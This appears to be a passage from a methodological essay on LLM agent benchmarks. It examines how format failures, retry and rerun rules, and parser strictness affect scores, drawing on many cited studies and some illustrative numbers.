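Wang and colleagues conclude that formatting differences don't substantially distort their comparison. This is reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max, because Qwen3.8-Max made far more format errors and still had the higher success rate, 55% against 41%. It is less convincing for Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-8B, which made the most errors and averaged 3.2 and 3.4 unusable replies in each affected episode. A task with N objects takes about 2N + 1 turns without mistakes, and the limit is 2N + 4, which leaves about three spare turns. If the unusable replies counted towards the limit, they could have used up all the spare turns.

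The conclusion also depends on letting episodes continue after an unusable reply. Under a rule like the one in AgentBench's database test, Qwen3.8-Max would have lost a third of its episodes. If those episodes had succeeded as often as the rest, losing them would have lowered its success rate to about 37%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The type of error also differs between models. Qwen3-VL-2B mostly left out the call (3,907 of its 4,257 errors), while RoboBrain2.5-8B mostly used a wrong function name or argument (503 of 608). Every model had a limit of 500 reasoning tokens, so it would be worth checking whether some of the missing calls came from replies that reached it.

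*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, gives a closer view of wrong arguments. In its one-shot setting, the model sees the whole home and gives all its actions at once. In its interactive setting, the model looks up devices and controls them over several turns. The table shows selected error counts.

| Error | Setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
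|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the home recorded | Interactive | 44 | 53 | 116 | 113 |
| No change to the home recorded | One-shot | 50 | 75 | 96 | 135 |
| Required argument missing | Interactive | 33 | 56 | 9 | 16 |
| Required argument missing | One-shot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong argument name | One-shot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| Too many tool calls | Interactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Failed request or unreadable JSON | One-shot | 1 | 58 | 2 | 24 |

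Missing arguments were much more common in the interactive setting, probably because the one-shot prompt lists every operation with its arguments, while an interactive model has to look them up. Interactive runs also involve more calls, so the counts aren't failure rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made many more of these errors when it worked interactively, but its overall success rate was higher, at 84.1% compared with 76.7% in the one-shot setting.

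A model may look up an operation's required arguments and still omit some of them. One model had to start a water heater. It found the right device and operation, and read that the operation needed a mode, a quantity and a temperature. It then supplied only the mode, and the simulator rejected the call.

Two of the labels cover more than one kind of failure. SMH-Bench classes episodes with no recorded change as "structured output" errors and takes them as evidence that models struggle to follow the required format. But in the interactive setting, the evaluator finds changes by comparing the home before and after the episode. An empty result shows only that nothing changed, which could also mean that the model gave up or asked an unnecessary question. The last row of the table combines failed requests, which may be the server's fault, with unreadable JSON, which usually isn't, so Claude's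 58 errors there can't be interpreted without separating the two.

### Whether a format failure should count against the model

The case for counting format failures is that an agent has to produce actions that software can use. If a heater never receives a temperature, the water stays cold, even if the model interpreted the request correctly. Following a stated format is also a skill, and Liu and colleagues list instruction following among the abilities their benchmark tests. If failures are excused, someone must interpret the unusable replies and may credit the model with actions it didn't select.

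The opposing argument is that the evaluator chose the format. A missing code block doesn't show whether a model can write database commands, the skill a database benchmark is supposed to measure. A company using the model could choose a format the model handles well or write a more tolerant parser in an afternoon. Counting the failure then lowers the model's score for a problem its users would never face. In the chess benchmark, where such failures ended most games by non-reasoning models, the score partly measures something other than chess.

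Much of this disagreement depends on whether the requirement exists outside the benchmark. A real water heater needs a temperature, and a real database rejects faulty syntax, so these errors should count under almost any view. The case for counting a missing "Final Answer:" line is weaker, because the line is required only by one harness. Forbidden actions should usually count, provided the information available to the model showed that the action was unavailable.

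Missing and unreadable actions are the hardest to judge. They should count as failures if the score is meant to predict performance in a product that uses the same format, but they are mainly measurement errors if it is meant to show a skill such as planning. Since readers may use one benchmark for both purposes, the main score should include all the model's failures, with the count for each label reported beside it. Dropping unreadable episodes from the average could inflate the score, because a model may break the format more often on the tasks that are hardest for it.

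## Deciding what happens after a failed reply

A failed reply can lead to an extra call or end the episode, depending on the harness's retry rule. LLM CHESS gives the model three attempts at each turn, while AgentBench's database test gave it one. The rule matters most for models that often break the format, so an evaluator should choose it before seeing any scores.

### The main options

| Response | Effect on the score | Cost |
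|---|---|---|
| End the episode | One bad reply counts as a failed task | Saves the remaining calls |
| Skip the turn | The model loses a turn, which matters if it has few to spare | One wasted call |
| Repair the text automatically | The failure disappears, but the model may get credit for an action it didn't choose | Almost nothing per reply, though someone has to write and check the rules |
| Send a retry prompt | Most failures disappear if the model can correct itself, but it may also gain information or another guess | One call per retry, and often a longer prompt afterwards |
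| Rerun the episode | The model gets a fresh attempt at the whole task | Up to a full episode |

Skipping works when the environment waits for the model, as a database does. It doesn't work in chess, where a player can't pass.

Automatic repair is safest when the text has only one possible meaning. A harness could safely convert "1...e5" to `e7e5`, because only one black pawn can move to that square. If the model wrote "Nd7" when both of its knights could reach d7, the software would have to pick a knight, and it might pick better than the model would have.

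Some failures need a clearer prompt instead. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The original prompt didn't specify how to label rankings or units, so the scorer rejected correct answers that gave a unit as `CP_MEUR` instead of "million euro". Even with up to three attempts per question, the score was 23.4 points lower than in a second run whose prompt stated the full format. Retries couldn't help because the harness accepted these answers and only the scorer rejected them. The study's scoring code can now treat a unit's code and description as equivalent, but it never treats percentages and percentage points as equivalent, because confusing them is a real error.

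A model may also reply without acting, for example by writing "I'll pick up the stapler" with no function call. The harness can prompt it to continue, but the model may have treated the task as finished. Sending this prompt only when the task is incomplete reveals part of the scoring result to the model. The harness can avoid this by sending a neutral message, whether or not the task is complete, that asks the model either to take its next action or to declare the task finished. The number of these messages also needs a limit, or a model that never acts will use up all its turns. In a customer-service test, the harness can usually pass the text to the simulated customer, because a reply without a tool call is an ordinary part of the conversation.

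### What retries are worth over 40 turns

If 2% of replies are unreadable and the harness allows no retries, 45% of 40-turn episodes survive. Now suppose it allows k retries per turn, each of which fails with probability r. The model loses a turn only if its first reply and all of its retries fail, so it survives n turns with probability

(1 − p × rᵏ)ⁿ

where p is the failure rate of first replies, 2% in this example.

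| Retries per turn | Chance that each retry fails | Episodes that survive 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 45% |
| Two | 2% | Above 99.9% |
| Two | 50% | 82% |
| Four | 50% | 95% |
| Two | 95% | 48% |

The value of retries depends mainly on whether the model repeats its mistakes. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of failing, three attempts all fail about eight times in a million. But a model that has just misread the format is likely to misread it again. If 95% of retries fail, allowing two of them lowers the failure rate only from 2% to about 1.8%.

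Retrying a failed reply adds few calls when failures are rare. If attempts are independent, a 40-turn episode needs about 41 calls on average. Rerunning the whole episode up to twice after an unreadable reply takes about 52 calls on average, and only 83% of tasks reach the end. Skipping the failed turn can also work well. If a task needs 40 usable replies and the limit is 43 turns, about 99% of episodes finish in time, provided failures are independent and a skipped turn does no other harm.

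### Whether models repeat their mistakes

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often retries work in a word-association test. Eight open models each received about 1.6 million lists of up to 16 words and had to choose the two words most closely related to a given word. A reply was compliant if it contained exactly two words, both from the list and neither the given word. After a non-compliant reply, the harness told the model that its answer was invalid and restated the rules. If that failed, the harness allowed up to five more attempts.

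The last column below shows the share of initially non-compliant replies that this procedure fixed.

| Model | Compliant at first | Compliant after retries | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| rnj-1 | 62.3% | 99.0% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 96.3% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 86.8% | 27% |
| Falcon3 10B | 89.1% | 96.3% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.1% | 96.3% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.5% | 97.1% | 69% |
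| Mistral Nemo | 92.9% | 98.8% | 83% |
| phi-4 | 96.9% | 98.8% | 61% |

With six extra attempts allowed, every model except Mistral 7B reached compliance between 96.3% and 99.0%, and those seven had started between 62.3% and 96.9%. rnj-1 failed most often at first but ended with the highest compliance. If each extra attempt had the same chance of failing, that chance would be about 55% for rnj-1 and 95% for Mistral 7B. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's initial failure rate to predict how much retries will help it.

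The harness limited replies to ten tokens, so a model that began with an introductory phrase could have run out of space before giving both words. The published figures don't show whether this explains Mistral 7B's results. The harness also used deterministic decoding for the first reply and the repair prompt. Resending an unchanged prompt that way would normally produce the same reply, so the five later attempts added some randomness.

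Necula tested whether a retry needs to explain what went wrong. The experiment used 30 questions, each asked three times under each rule. Claude answered 51.1% correctly with one attempt, and 76.7% with up to three attempts and an error message after each failure. It scored the same when the harness resent the original request after each failure without mentioning the error. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two retry methods runs from 12 points in favour of error messages to 13 points in favour of resending the request, so either could still be moderately better than the other.

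These retries also accounted for only about 16 points of the 26-point gain. The harness retried 20 of the 90 runs after showing the model the error message, and 14 of those runs then produced correct answers. With blind retries, 10 of 15 retried runs became correct, which added about 11 points. The rest of each gain came from better first attempts, which probably differed by chance because all three rules used the same first prompt.

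Blind retries worked because many of the failures varied from one draft to the next. With one attempt, 15 of the 90 programs failed because they loaded a Python module that the safety checker banned. When the harness allowed up to two retries, only two runs still failed for that reason. In both retry conditions, the harness retried only programs that failed to run or broke the output format, so the retries never showed the model whether a number was wrong.

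Other mistakes are more persistent. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang et al., 2026) collected moments from real agent sessions at which an agent had behaved badly, then asked nine frontier models for the next reply. In 48 cases where earlier attempts had repeatedly failed, the models changed their approach appropriately only 25.0% of the time. In 126 cases where an error message specified the correction, they applied it 40.9% of the time. These aren't typical retry success rates, because the cases were chosen for being difficult and a model could avoid the original mistake but still fail the scoring rubric. Kimi-K3 passed 57.8% of the cases with a correction in the message, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best model overall, passed 27.8%, so the same retry prompt may help one model much more than another.

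Sometimes every attempt fails for a reason outside the model's control. In *When the harness decides success* (2026), three runs each ended after the model returned four empty replies in a row to a request for a summary. Each time, its reasoning had used up the 8,192-token output limit. More retries would probably have failed too, so the researchers raised the limit to 65,536 tokens and replaced one of the runs.

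### When a retry prompt becomes help with the task

A retry prompt can reveal more than the fact that a reply failed. The table shows four levels of detail a chess harness could provide.

| What the prompt reveals | Example | What the model gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the reply failed | "Invalid. Try again." | Another attempt |
| The format rule | "Write `make_move`, then the starting and ending squares." | A reminder of the syntax |
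| The reason for rejection | "That move leaves your king in check." | A fact about the position |
| The allowed actions | A list of every legal move | No need to work out which moves are legal |

A format reminder is a repair if the original prompt already stated the rule. Telling the model why its reply was rejected can be either a repair or help with the task. "I found no command in your reply" concerns syntax, but telling a model playing chess that its king is in check corrects its understanding of the game. A list of legal moves gives more help, and is fair only if the test isn't meant to measure whether the model can find them.

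Even the message "invalid" can help a model if the harness sends it after a forbidden action. A model that has lost track of the board could keep trying moves until one happens to be legal. The word-association test had the same problem because choosing a word outside the list also triggered a retry, and some retries changed the model's choice of words as well as correcting the format. The test had no right answers, so the new choices changed the data without raising a score.

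Rules for illegal moves can decide games in competitions. Some chess leaderboards for language models count a second illegal move as a loss. Chess.com's preview of a Kaggle tournament for eight leading models, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), warned that such models make illegal moves but didn't give a rule for handling them. The rule matters especially in a single-elimination event, because a model that forfeits a match is out of the tournament.

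Extra guesses can greatly raise a model's score. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), an early coding benchmark, tested models on database questions and Linux tasks. In the "Try Again" condition, the model wrote a command, saw its output and could try again until it got a perfect score or had used ten turns. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the database questions with one attempt and 73.7% with "Try Again".

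Much of this gain probably came from exploring the database, which is a legitimate part of an interactive task. But the harness also used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never had to judge whether it had finished, whereas under the ReAct prompt it did. On the Linux tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 46.5% with "Try Again" and 20.5% with ReAct. On the database questions, it scored 47.3% with "Try Again" and 58.7% with ReAct. Neither comparison isolates the effect of prompting style, because the stopping rule changed too. Extra turns helped some models very little. Google's text-bison-001 rose only from 11.5% to 12.9% on the database questions, and Yang and colleagues found that models often repeated earlier actions in later turns.

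### Corrective feedback on the 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three grid. A player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used this puzzle in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* to test prompting styles and retry prompts together. Four models attempted the same 50 puzzles without tools, giving a complete list of moves in one reply.

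The study compared three prompts. The direct-answer prompt, which the study calls "Zero-Shot", asked for only the list of moves. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included three worked example puzzles. The "Algorithm-of-Thought" prompt used the same three puzzles to demonstrate a search that scored each possible move by how far it left the tiles from their final positions.

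On the first attempt, GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with the search prompt, 22% with chain-of-thought and about 8% with the direct-answer prompt. The longer prompts didn't help the other models. GPT-5-mini did best with the direct-answer prompt, at 8%, and refused or asked for clarification more often with the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, also with the direct-answer prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

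Llama scored zero under all three prompts, so the scores alone don't show that its failures changed with the prompt. It mostly made invalid moves under the direct-answer and search prompts, but its parse errors rose sharply under chain-of-thought because many replies contained no list of moves to extract.

After each failed puzzle, the model got up to three more attempts under each of three kinds of feedback. "Repeat" feedback gave only the board. "Specific" feedback also explained the failure, for example by naming the invalid move. "Suggestive" feedback added the number of moves in the shortest solution. A reply with no list of moves got a message that the answer's format was invalid, and a refusal got a reminder that the puzzle was solvable.

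| Model | Best first-attempt score | Best score after feedback | Prompt and feedback for the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | Search prompt, suggestive |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | Direct-answer prompt with repeat, or search prompt with suggestive |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | Chain-of-thought prompt, repeat |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | None |

More detailed feedback wasn't always better. GPT-5-Thinking improved with each level of feedback under the direct-answer and search prompts but got worse under chain-of-thought. GPT-5-mini also got worse under chain-of-thought. With 50 puzzles, small changes between levels could be due to chance.

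All three kinds of feedback helped with the task itself, because each new attempt started from the last valid board the model had reached. The model kept its progress and received the correct position. In one printed example, GPT-5-mini made thirteen legal moves before an invalid one, then six more before another, and solved the puzzle on its third attempt. Schepanowski and Ling intended "repeat" to isolate the effect of an extra attempt, but it also includes the benefit of the corrected board. Restarting from the original position would have separated the two effects.

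GPT-5-Thinking used an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on the puzzles it solved in its best condition. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough.

In a final condition, an external move validator listed the legal moves on every turn. The model chose one, saw the updated board and continued for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every attempt, Gemini in 92% of attempts and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini reached the 50-move limit in 68% of attempts.

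This doesn't show that a list of legal moves makes models worse, because the validator prompt also required a single number with no explanation and made the model choose one move at a time instead of planning a whole solution. The prompt showed only the latest move, yet returning to any earlier position ended the attempt. A model that immediately reversed its last move was ignoring an instruction, but one that returned to a much older position had no record of having been there. In LLM CHESS, by contrast, both models scored higher when the prompt always included the legal moves.

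### When to rerun an episode

A rerun gives the model another chance at the whole episode, so the reason for rerunning matters more than how many reruns are allowed. One simple rule is to rerun an episode if its answer is empty or unreadable, but never because the answer is wrong.

This rule prevents the worst distortion but still raises the scores of unstable agents. Suppose an agent returns nothing on 20% of questions and answers half of the rest correctly. Its score is 40% on the first run and 50% if the evaluator reruns every empty answer. Also giving the agent one independent retry on each wrong answer would raise the score to 75%. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability when testing agents on 581 questions about the files on three simulated personal computers. ChatGPT's agent mode often took 10 to 15 minutes per question. Its output was frequently incomplete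 or lacked file references, so it needed another run, which a user would also have had to wait for.

Infrastructure failures are a clearer case. *AstronOS* (2026) counts an interruption caused by a provider's lack of capacity as a technical retry, but a completed run with a wrong result as a task failure. Scoring can also fail. *After the Fix* (2026) doesn't count formatting errors during judging against the agent, and it keeps valid low scores instead of repeating the judgment.

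The evaluator should decide whether to rerun before seeing the score. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), an authorization error made every session fail within seconds, and the software recorded the empty results as rounds without improvement. The operator cancelled those rounds before seeing the affected run's exam score and set the records aside instead of deleting them, so readers can still check the decision.

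### A retry policy and what to log

The policy below suits a test of skill at the task. A test for a particular product should copy that product's own rules.

| Failure | Response | Does it use up one of the model's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure failure | Resend the request, then rerun the episode if the fault continues | No |
| Truncated reply | Raise the limit for every model and rerun the affected episodes | No |
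| Missing action | Ask the model to act or declare that it has finished, at most twice in a row | No |
| Unreadable action | Repair it if it has only one possible meaning, otherwise restate the format and allow two retries | No |
| Wrong argument | Return the error message the real tool would give | Yes |
| Forbidden action | Return the environment's usual response, without listing the alternatives | Yes |

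Every model should get the same messages and the same number of retries. If a retry succeeds, the harness can remove the failed reply from the record so that the model doesn't copy it later. It should do this for all models or none. Two retries are a reasonable starting point, and a small trial will show whether they're enough. If a model still fails most of its second retries, a clearer prompt or a different format will probably help more than a third retry.

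For each failed reply, the log should contain the original text, its label, any automatic repair, the exact retry message and the model's next reply. It should also record the sampling settings, the extra tokens and time, and whether the failed reply stayed in the prompt. For each rerun, evaluators should keep the original episode and note why they repeated it and whether anyone had already seen the score. Summaries can omit reruns. For example, AstronOS's internal archive lists three interrupted attempts, but its shorter record lists only two.

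An evaluator can also use this log to calculate the score under a stricter rule without rerunning the test, by counting an episode as failed if any reply in it needed a repair or retry. If the test had ended each episode at its first failed reply, the evaluator couldn't calculate the more lenient score, because the log wouldn't show what the model would have done next.

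## Separating format effects from skill

A log of failed replies shows how often a model broke the format, but not why a new prompt changed its score. The prompt may have reduced format failures, improved the model's decisions, or both. Telling these effects apart requires extra scoring rules and control prompts.

*Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* set out a four-step protocol for separating format effects from ability in July 2026. It tests "skills", which are instructions that one model writes from successful attempts and an evaluator then adds to another model's prompt. A skill may contain good advice about choosing functions, but it may also mention the labels the scorer expects. The researchers had GPT-4o write a skill from high-scoring attempts by Qwen3-235B, then gave it to models of many sizes on 300 single-reply tasks from BFCL, the Berkeley tool-use leaderboard.

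### Rescoring the same answers in one standard form

The protocol starts by changing the scorer and leaving the model's answers alone. The new scorer treats `name`, `function` and `function_name` as the same label, and does likewise for the labels that introduce the arguments. It still rejects a wrong function or a missing argument. The observed gain then splits into two parts:

observed gain = (observed gain − gain after conversion) + gain after conversion

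The part in brackets comes from labels alone. For Qwen3-8B, the skill raised the score by 11.3 points under the original scorer and by 3.7 points after conversion, so about 7.6 points of the original gain came from labels.

Format can also account for an apparent loss. With the skill, Qwen3-14B scored 11.7 points lower before conversion but only 1.0 point lower after it. Of the 48 tasks that the model got right without the skill and wrong with it, 35 became correct after conversion, mostly ones where the skill had led the model to write `function_name`. Qwen3-4B lost 16.7 points before conversion and still lost 11.0 after it, so most of that loss was real, or at least had another cause.

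Rescoring is easy here because each task has one reply. In an interactive test, a new scorer can't recover the observation that a rejected call would have returned, so either the harness must convert calls during the episode or the evaluator must resume from the failed turn.

### Prompts that teach only the format

The next step compares the full skill with a format-only prompt, which explains the format but gives no advice about the task. This prompt contained an instruction to write a JSON object with only the keys `name` and `arguments`, along with an example. The table shows each model's original score and the change in percentage points under each prompt, all measured with the original scorer.

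| Model | No added prompt | Full skill | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | +17.7 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | +11.3 | +21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | −11.7 | +15.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | −11.3 | −8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | +16.7 | +17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.3% | +1.0 | +65.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.3% | −16.0 | +31.7 |

The format-only prompt matched or beat the full skill for every model in the table except Qwen3-1.7B. Llama-3.1-70B's 65-point gain came almost entirely from using the expected key. Only 1% of its original answers used the key `name`, and the gain shrinks to 5.7 points when the scorer accepts the alternative keys.

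If a format-only prompt does as well as the full skill, format instructions are enough to produce the gain. The skill's advice may still be useful, as the researchers acknowledge. When they removed the format cues from the skill and kept the advice, Qwen3-8B still gained 10.3 points, close to the 11.3 it gained with the full skill. Apparently, either the format instructions or the advice could produce that gain without the other.

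For Qwen3-1.7B, the evidence suggests that the skill's advice, rather than its format cues, improved the score. The skill without format cues raised the score by 16.7 points, and the full skill raised it by 17.7 points with or without conversion. The model's success rate at recognising requests that no available function could serve rose from 48.6% to 75.7%, which looks more like better decisions than better formatting.

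Controls of this kind can also show a clear effect of content. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tested agents that could look up documentation about a payments database. In a "hollow" version, the tools, instructions and rules stayed the same, but each lookup returned a message that no documentation was available. Restoring the documentation raised accuracy on hard tasks by 26 to 36 points for all four models. Compared with a bare database, the hollow version raised accuracy by 0 to 5 points for two models and 14 to 15 for the other two.

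### Rebuilding the prompt from different examples

GPT-4o had written the original skill from high-scoring attempts only. These attempts nearly always use the labels the scorer accepts, so the skill could include those labels along with any useful advice. For the "repaired" skill, Qwen3-32B wrote new instructions from a balanced set of high- and low-scoring attempts.

With the repaired skill, Qwen3-8B's gain of 11.3 points became a loss of 7.7, and Qwen3-1.7B's gain fell from 17.7 points to 3.3. But the repair changed the model that wrote the skill, its instructions and the examples all at once, so this comparison can't show which change caused the drop. Another test varied the writer and the examples separately. For Qwen3-8B, skills written from high-scoring examples raised the score by about 11 points whichever model wrote them, while skills written from balanced examples lowered it by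 3.8 points with GPT-4o as the writer and 7.7 with Qwen3-32B. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice of writer.

That explanation fits Qwen3-1.7B less well. Skills produced from three new sets of high-scoring examples lowered its score by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for balanced sets. The original skill may have been unusually helpful, and the procedure may rarely produce one like it. If so, its gain is weak evidence for a general claim about skills, but it still isn't a format effect.

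### Testing the result on other benchmarks

The last step is to check whether a gain persists when the required format changes. API-Bank, another function-calling benchmark, expects calls in square brackets. Telling the models to use BFCL's JSON format instead cut their average score from 50.2% to 7.5%. Converting the same answers to bracket notation raised it to 51.0%, so the models were still choosing the right calls about as often as before.

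A skill written for API-Bank itself raised Qwen3-8B's score from 51.3% to 70.3%. A hand-written prompt of the same length, with only general advice about calling functions, reached 70.0%, so the skill's specific lessons added almost nothing to the general advice. A format-only prompt reached 52.9%. The gain over the format-only prompt probably reflects better decisions, since the bracket format was already clear.

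The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on Spider, in which models write database queries. It scored 5.0% when the scorer required a bare query and 66.3% when the scorer first removed any surrounding text. With a format-only prompt, it scored 64.7% under both scoring methods. The model wrote queries about equally well with both prompts, so almost all of the 60-point improvement in the strict score came from leaving out the surrounding text.

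The evidence for a format effect is strong for Llama-3.1-70B and for Spider, mixed for Qwen3-8B and weak for Qwen3-1.7B. Gemma-3-4B remained an exception when tested with BFCL's official prompt, which already states the format. It still scored 3.1 points higher with the skill than without it. Most results come from single runs, and none of these benchmarks tests a long episode.

### Why scoring only readable episodes can mislead

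A comparison of two models can be unfair even if the evaluator drops every episode lost to a format failure and scores only the rest, as the following invented example shows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 40% | 45% |
| Readable episodes that failed | 30% | 50% |
| Episodes lost to format failures | 30% | 5% |
| Success among readable episodes | 57.1% | 47.4% |
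| Possible success with perfect formatting | 40% to 70% | 45% to 50% |

B leads by 5 points when every episode counts, and A leads by almost 10 when only readable ones do. The last row shows what each model could score if it never broke the format. If a model succeeds in a share s of episodes and loses a share f to format failures, that score lies between s (if it would have failed all the lost episodes) and s + f (if it would have won them all). *Semantic Apertures* (2026) applies the same formula to answers missing because of technical faults.

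These bounds assume that better formatting would not change the outcomes of the readable episodes. They leave out the chance variation from testing a limited number of episodes, so they aren't confidence intervals.

A's range contains all of B's, so the ranking is undetermined. A is ahead if it would have won more than a third of the episodes it lost to format failures, and behind if it would have won fewer than a sixth. Between those figures, the ranking depends on how B would have done in its own lost episodes. Using A's readable-only score of 57.1% means assuming that format failures occur at random, so that A would have won the same share of the episodes it lost to them.

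Format failures are often more common on harder tasks. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave unreadable answers to 5.2% of the questions in an easy science test and 47.4% of those in MMLU-Pro, a much harder test. Long episodes, which are often harder, are also more likely to contain a format failure, so the readable episodes may be an easier sample than the full test.

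In one published case, this bias pushed a score above the maximum possible for the full set of tasks. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested models on groups of six related tasks and counted the groups in which every answer was right. One model reached a token limit and left answers incomplete in 144 of 1,440 groups. Among the complete groups, 38.7% were fully correct. If every incomplete answer had been right, the figure for all groups would have been 36.5%, because most of the incomplete groups already contained a wrong answer.

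Dropping unreadable replies distorts a comparison less when it affects the conditions equally. When *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested document classification, dropping these replies raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by about three points under each of three prompts and didn't change how the prompts ranked. In the example, it removes six times as many episodes for model A as for model B, so we can't assume that their ranking would stay the same.

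### Narrowing the bounds

The easiest way to recover lost episodes is to use a lenient parser, which accepts small departures from the format. Suppose the evaluator reruns the invented test with such a parser. A now succeeds in 50% of episodes and loses 10%, while B succeeds in 46% and loses 3%. The ranges become 50% to 60% for A and 46% to 49% for B, so A is ahead.

This conclusion depends on the parser reading the replies correctly. If 5 of A's 50 points come from episodes in which the parser chose an action for A, those episodes are uncertain too, and A's range widens to 45–60%, which again overlaps with B's.

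Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that the same answers to school maths problems scored 54.6%, 87.9% or 90.4%, depending on which of three extraction rules was used. The lowest score came from a loose rule that looked for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", and sometimes picked up a number from the middle of a calculation. In an interactive test, a rule like this would pick the wrong command more often under a reasoning prompt, because replies with reasoning mention more commands.

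Strict extraction can be just as misleading. In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with a two-billion-parameter model he had trained on examples ending in the required answer line. The smaller model led 82.5% to 80.0% when software graded most tasks by looking for that line. When a language model judged the full replies, Haiku led 98.5% to 91.5%, and a second judge from another developer gave nearly the same result.

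To avoid replacing one bias with another, *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps the strict score as the official result and uses lenient parsing only to diagnose failures. Verma recommends checking any extraction rule against a hand-labelled sample.

Reading a sample of failures and applying the failure labels described earlier also helps to separate replies with a misplaced bracket from replies with no usable decision. In a multi-turn test, a reader can judge whether a reply contained a sound action, but not whether the episode would have succeeded had the reply been formatted correctly. Finding that out requires correcting the reply and resuming the episode from that turn.

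Suppose the evaluator does this for 50 randomly chosen episodes that A lost, and 20 of them (40%) succeed. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 28% to 54%. A's estimated success rate with perfect formatting is then 40% + 0.30 × 40% = 52%, with an interval of about 48% to 56%. This is much narrower than the original 40% to 70%, but it still slightly overlaps B's range.

The person reading the replies can introduce bias by correcting a poor action or by judging a familiar model more generously. Hiding the model's name and the prompt condition reduces this risk. The sample should also be random, because a sample of only difficult replies can reveal parser errors but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

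An evaluator comparing two prompts should check replies to the same tasks under both. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used language models as raters to check an automatic scorer. The scorer looked accurate overall but wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless replies under one prompt and 33.3% under another. On matched cases, the measured effect of one prompt change was 9.3 points using the scorer and 2.3 points using the main rater's labels.

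Having the model practice the required format before a test prevents format failures, so evaluators don't have to interpret them afterwards. Before a chess test, for example, the harness could ask the model to write the command that moves a pawn from e7 to e5. This requires no skill at chess, so an error points to a problem with the format. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark design, recommends testing formatting skills separately.

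If practice cut A's lost episodes to 4% and raised its success rate to 52%, while B succeeded in 46% of episodes and lost 2%, A's range would be 52% to 56% and B's would be 46% to 48%, so A would be ahead. But practice can also teach the task, particularly if the examples show good decisions, and it may help one model more than another. The format-only prompt that helped most of the models on BFCL made Qwen3-32B worse. Practice examples should therefore come from outside the test, and every model should get the same ones.

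### Changing reasoning and format separately

An evaluator who adds a reasoning instruction often also relaxes the parser so that it can find an action after a paragraph of text. To measure the effect of each change separately, the evaluator needs to test the prompt with and without the instruction under both the strict and the lenient parser. In the invented results below, the prompt always asks for the command on the last line. The strict parser accepts only the exact command on that line, while the lenient parser also accepts harmless variations.

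| | Strict parser | Lenient parser | Effect of the lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning instruction | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Reasoning instruction | 42% | 60% | +18 |
| Effect of the instruction | +2 | +14 | |

The main effect of a change is its average effect across both settings of the other factor:

- Reasoning instruction: (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 points
- Lenient parser: (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 points

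The interaction measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here it is 14 − 2 = 12 points. The parser's effects give the same answer, 18 − 6 = 12. Some statistical software reports half this figure. The instruction hardly helps under the strict parser, so its main effect of 8 points doesn't describe either setting well.

Counting format failures in each cell can help explain the interaction. If the strict parser caused 8% of episodes to fail without the reasoning instruction and 22% with it, the likely explanation is that reasoning improved the model's decisions but also made its commands harder to parse. If the two rates were equal, the evaluator would need another explanation, and could use placebo thoughts to test whether the content of the reasoning matters.

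If the evaluator ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells, they would see the score rise from 40% to 60%. This 20-point gain equals the sum of the two main effects, 8 + 12, but main effects of 20 and 0, or 30 and −10, would produce the same total. Running more episodes in those two cells would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it between the two effects.

Two large effects can also nearly cancel. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested GPT-5-nano on writing tasks with thinking on and off, and with free text or LaTeX, a typesetting notation.

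| | Free text | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 61.7 | 56.9 |
| Thinking on | 71.1 | 63.2 |

Turning thinking on raised the score by 7.9 points on average, and switching to LaTeX lowered it by 6.4. An evaluator who made both changes at once would see a gain of only 1.5 points and might conclude that neither mattered. The interaction was −3.1 points, so LaTeX lowered the score slightly more when the model was thinking.

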